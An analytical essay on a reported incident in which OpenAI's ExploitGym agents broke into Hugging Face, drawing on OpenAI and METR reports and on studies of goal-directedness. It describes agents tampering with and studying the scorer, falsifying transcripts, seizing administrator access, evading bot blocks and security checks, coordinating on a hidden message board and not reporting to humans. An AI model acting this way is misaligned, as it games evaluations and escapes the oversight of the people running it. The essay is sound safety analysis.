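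There had been signs since May, when agents in training started leaving one another messages in the software store. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that ExploitGym agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used, switched to a fresh copy of the store, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

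### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI concludes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July, along with a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

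METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons in each agent's transcript, and one agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
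| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these motive labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and show how the scorer graded it.

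METR's reading fits the rest of the evidence better. The agents on the board already had a way to produce the flag, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to steal a solution. The difference matters for safety because an agent that studies the scorer is trying to control how others judge its work, whereas stealing an answer is only a shortcut. But METR found that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and saw only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

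The reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their own records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs available to its graders and monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, that showed false results for some commands. All were obvious small-scale tests. The two organisations may be describing different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Overseers can rely on the record of an agent's commands as evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

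### Subgoals, comparison and division of labour

The agents' written reasoning contains planning at several levels. Pieced together from METR's account, the main plan ran as follows:

1. Get a passing score on a task that can't be solved.
2. To do that, make the flag look as if it had come from the intended weakness.
3. To do that, find out how the scorer works.
4. To do that, look for information about earlier test runs.
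5. To do that, get into Hugging Face, which might hold it.

Each line after the first is a subgoal of the line above it. These subgoals are also abstract variables, since "get into Hugging Face" stands for thousands of possible commands without specifying which to use.

At least one agent explicitly compared outcomes. It had suggested that agents leave behind small programs that would report on the scorer after their runs ended. Near the end of its own run, it considered leaving a more ambitious program that would also interfere with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing the task. On those figures, its chance of passing was about 95% without the program and at most 80% with it. It deleted the program minutes before submitting.

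This is much closer to the full definition of planning than anything in the experiments on rhymes. The agent had a goal, two candidate plans, a prediction for each and a rule for choosing between them. But its model of consequences was wrong because, like the others, it believed there might be a strict scorer. The group wasted days on that false belief even though its agents could plan competently.

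The group also divided its work. One agent with a large budget was working on the same task as the agent that had started the board, and took over its notes. It then assigned others to three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering transcripts and tampering with the scoring. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The recipients often delegated parts to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had work traceable to it. Agents also claimed ownership of shared resources and let one another veto risky steps, but this did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to its plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

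The agents usually made new attempts when they met an obstacle. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, they looked for ways around the block. When sandboxes began to reset without warning, the agents suspected a memory shortage, dropped that theory after finding counterexamples, and built a system to record when resets happened. They also made confident but wrong predictions about the next wave of resets.

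The attack grew out of a search for information, and no agent on the board seems to have intended it at the start. Agents often had no clear idea how the search would help them. Many hoped only to find something useful or joined work that was already under way. The agents planned over days in the sense that they kept aims and passed them on, but they chose most of their steps as opportunities appeared rather than carrying out one long plan.

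All this evidence comes from transcripts and actions. Neither report examines the networks' activations, and the investigators couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The evidence therefore can't show whether the model planned latently before it wrote, or whether its written reasons were always the real ones. But the messages did affect behavior, because other agents read the assignments and carried them out.

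### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizon metric puts the agents' persistence in context. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

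METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer distinguish the strongest models well. It also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. A model could finish a 16-hour task by solving one small problem after another, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. One agent's time horizon doesn't predict what hundreds can do together, either. METR thinks the group at Hugging Face reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

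### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's review of the models' training after the incident gives some direct support to the premise that training rewards planning. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the rules. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

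Agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, also rose sharply. These increases are consistent with reward strengthening the behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the faulty exercises. It is also unclear how much training strengthened planning and how much it strengthened a habit of trying every available tool when stuck.

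The agents had broad abilities, as the premise about general planners requires. They ran experiments, managed hundreds of workers and invented a way to sign messages so that no agent could impersonate another. But nearly all of this concerned computers, and the test was about hacking.

That last fact also makes the incident weaker evidence in the dispute between Gillen and mattmacdermott over whether an AI doing research would break into a server to get more computing power. These agents did treat a company's servers as a means of getting past an obstacle, as Gillen would expect, but their training had included similar shortcuts and their prompts were already about hacking. A break-in by an agent asked to do ordinary research would be stronger evidence.

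The agents did not use every means they thought of. One that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person. This limit was odd, since the agents were willing to break into a company.

### Task-bound and lasting goals

A system can pursue a goal in three ways. The goal can come from its instructions, and a new prompt then replaces it. The system can also learn from reward to pursue success at whatever task it has, by any means that works. Such a goal is task-bound because it ends with each task, but the tendency remains in the network's weights and produces a similar goal in the next task. Or the system can have a lasting goal of its own, which it pursues across tasks and would put ahead of its current task if the two conflicted.

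Instructions alone can't explain the break-in. The agents knew they were supposed to use only the intended weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Later, though, many agents were following instructions from the agents that coordinated the board.

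A task-bound goal of getting a passing score explains much more, including why agents with impossible tasks dominated the board, why they focused so heavily on the scorer, and why the main coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when its servers turned out to have no link to the test. If the network had been pursuing access to other computers for its own sake, agents with easy tasks should have shown up too. This evidence isn't decisive, because an agent with an easy task may finish before it has time to explore. In a forum discussion of an article from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by one of the investigators, a reader similarly suggests that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator become useful ways to do that.

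The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain this way. Many risked their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some left behind programs whose results would arrive after their own runs had ended, so only other agents could benefit. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would not do this. Several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. But one still had a very large budget left and agreed to end its run only after others urged it to.

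The agents may have helped each other because of their training. OpenAI had rewarded its models for collaborating through an official tool, and it thinks this behaviour carried over to the message board. Helping could therefore be a learned habit that the board triggered, but it could also be the beginning of a goal that extends beyond a single task. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give the same model unrelated tasks in which helping other agents would interfere with following its instructions, and see whether it helped consistently. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse.

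In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it used the instructions and software from its products. A lasting goal should be less sensitive to such a change, unless the model was hiding it. The incident is therefore good evidence of a goal that OpenAI didn't choose, but probably one limited to the task. Nothing in either report requires a lasting goal to explain it.

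### Resources, correction and survival

The incident fits well with the premise that most goals favour gaining resources. The agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights, often before identifying a use for them. In two-thirds of the sample in METR's table, the agents sought shared infrastructure or credentials, although neither was part of any ExploitGym task.

The agents also avoided some forms of correction. They worked around automated security checks at both companies and tried to remove evidence from their transcripts. METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person or anyone else outside the board, and none reported it.

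The agents did not, however, prioritize their own survival. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, and one coordinator approved such a test only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because staying in operation is useful only as a means, and the group could still pursue its aim after losing a member. Overseers therefore shouldn't expect to recognize a dangerous group of agents by each member's resistance to being switched off.

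### Plans that people could have read

The last premise, that overseers cannot see the problem in time, held in practice, but not because the plans were hidden in activations. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought, and thousands of messages on the board were in more or less readable English. OpenAI still took nine days from the start of the break-in on 11 July to identify its agents as the likely source.

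OpenAI's products use a second model to review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI says this system would have caught most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested, but the system was not running during the evaluation. The incident is therefore evidence that written reasoning can expose a harmful plan, but that this protects people only if a person or program reads the reasoning and can intervene.

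### How consistently models pursue a goal

The break-in is a single incident, and the 700 agents that took part influenced one another, so they are not 700 independent observations. Controlled experiments can measure more directly whether models pursue goals consistently.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They measured the skills needed for a task separately, worked out how well the model should do if it used them fully, and compared this with how well it did. For example, a model isn't fully goal-directed if it can measure a block accurately when that is its only task, but measures carelessly when it has to build a tower. Most of the models they tested weren't fully goal-directed, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

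That method takes the goal as given. This matters in cases like ExploitGym, where the agents were strongly directed at a passing score but only weakly at the task their instructions described.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as a system with the wrong goal might, or by doing something different each time. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

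error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

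Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl. The networks learned from 20,000 of its paths and then had to take 2,048 steps using their own predictions. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

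This result bears on learned optimisers only indirectly. The networks copied the steps of a program that someone else had written, and nothing shows that they searched internally or represented an objective. The measured variance could also come from a consistent error. The networks always chose their most likely output, so their final positions could differ only because their starting positions did. If a network always stopped halfway to the lowest point, starts on opposite sides would end on opposite sides. Their average could be exactly right, and the measure would count the error as variance.

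The programming results have a similar limitation. If a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that fails the test every time has an incoherence of 0, even if its code is wrong in a different way on each attempt. An agent with a steady goal could have a high incoherence because it tries many methods and some of them work. The study is good evidence that long tasks make results less predictable, but weaker evidence about whether a model has a stable goal.

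Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but they make an exception for badly specified rewards. They believe their own tasks had little of this problem, and they worry that where it exists, it will account for most of the remaining error as models improve. The Hugging Face incident falls within that exception according to OpenAI's account, which describes shortcuts being rewarded.

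Their results also suggest why a group of agents can be more capable than its members. Averaging several independent attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. The message board had a comparable effect because it let agents repeat one another's experiments, correct mistakes and replace members that crashed. The agents did not correct their belief that a strict scorer was reading their transcripts, because they were mostly copies of one model and had read the same paper.
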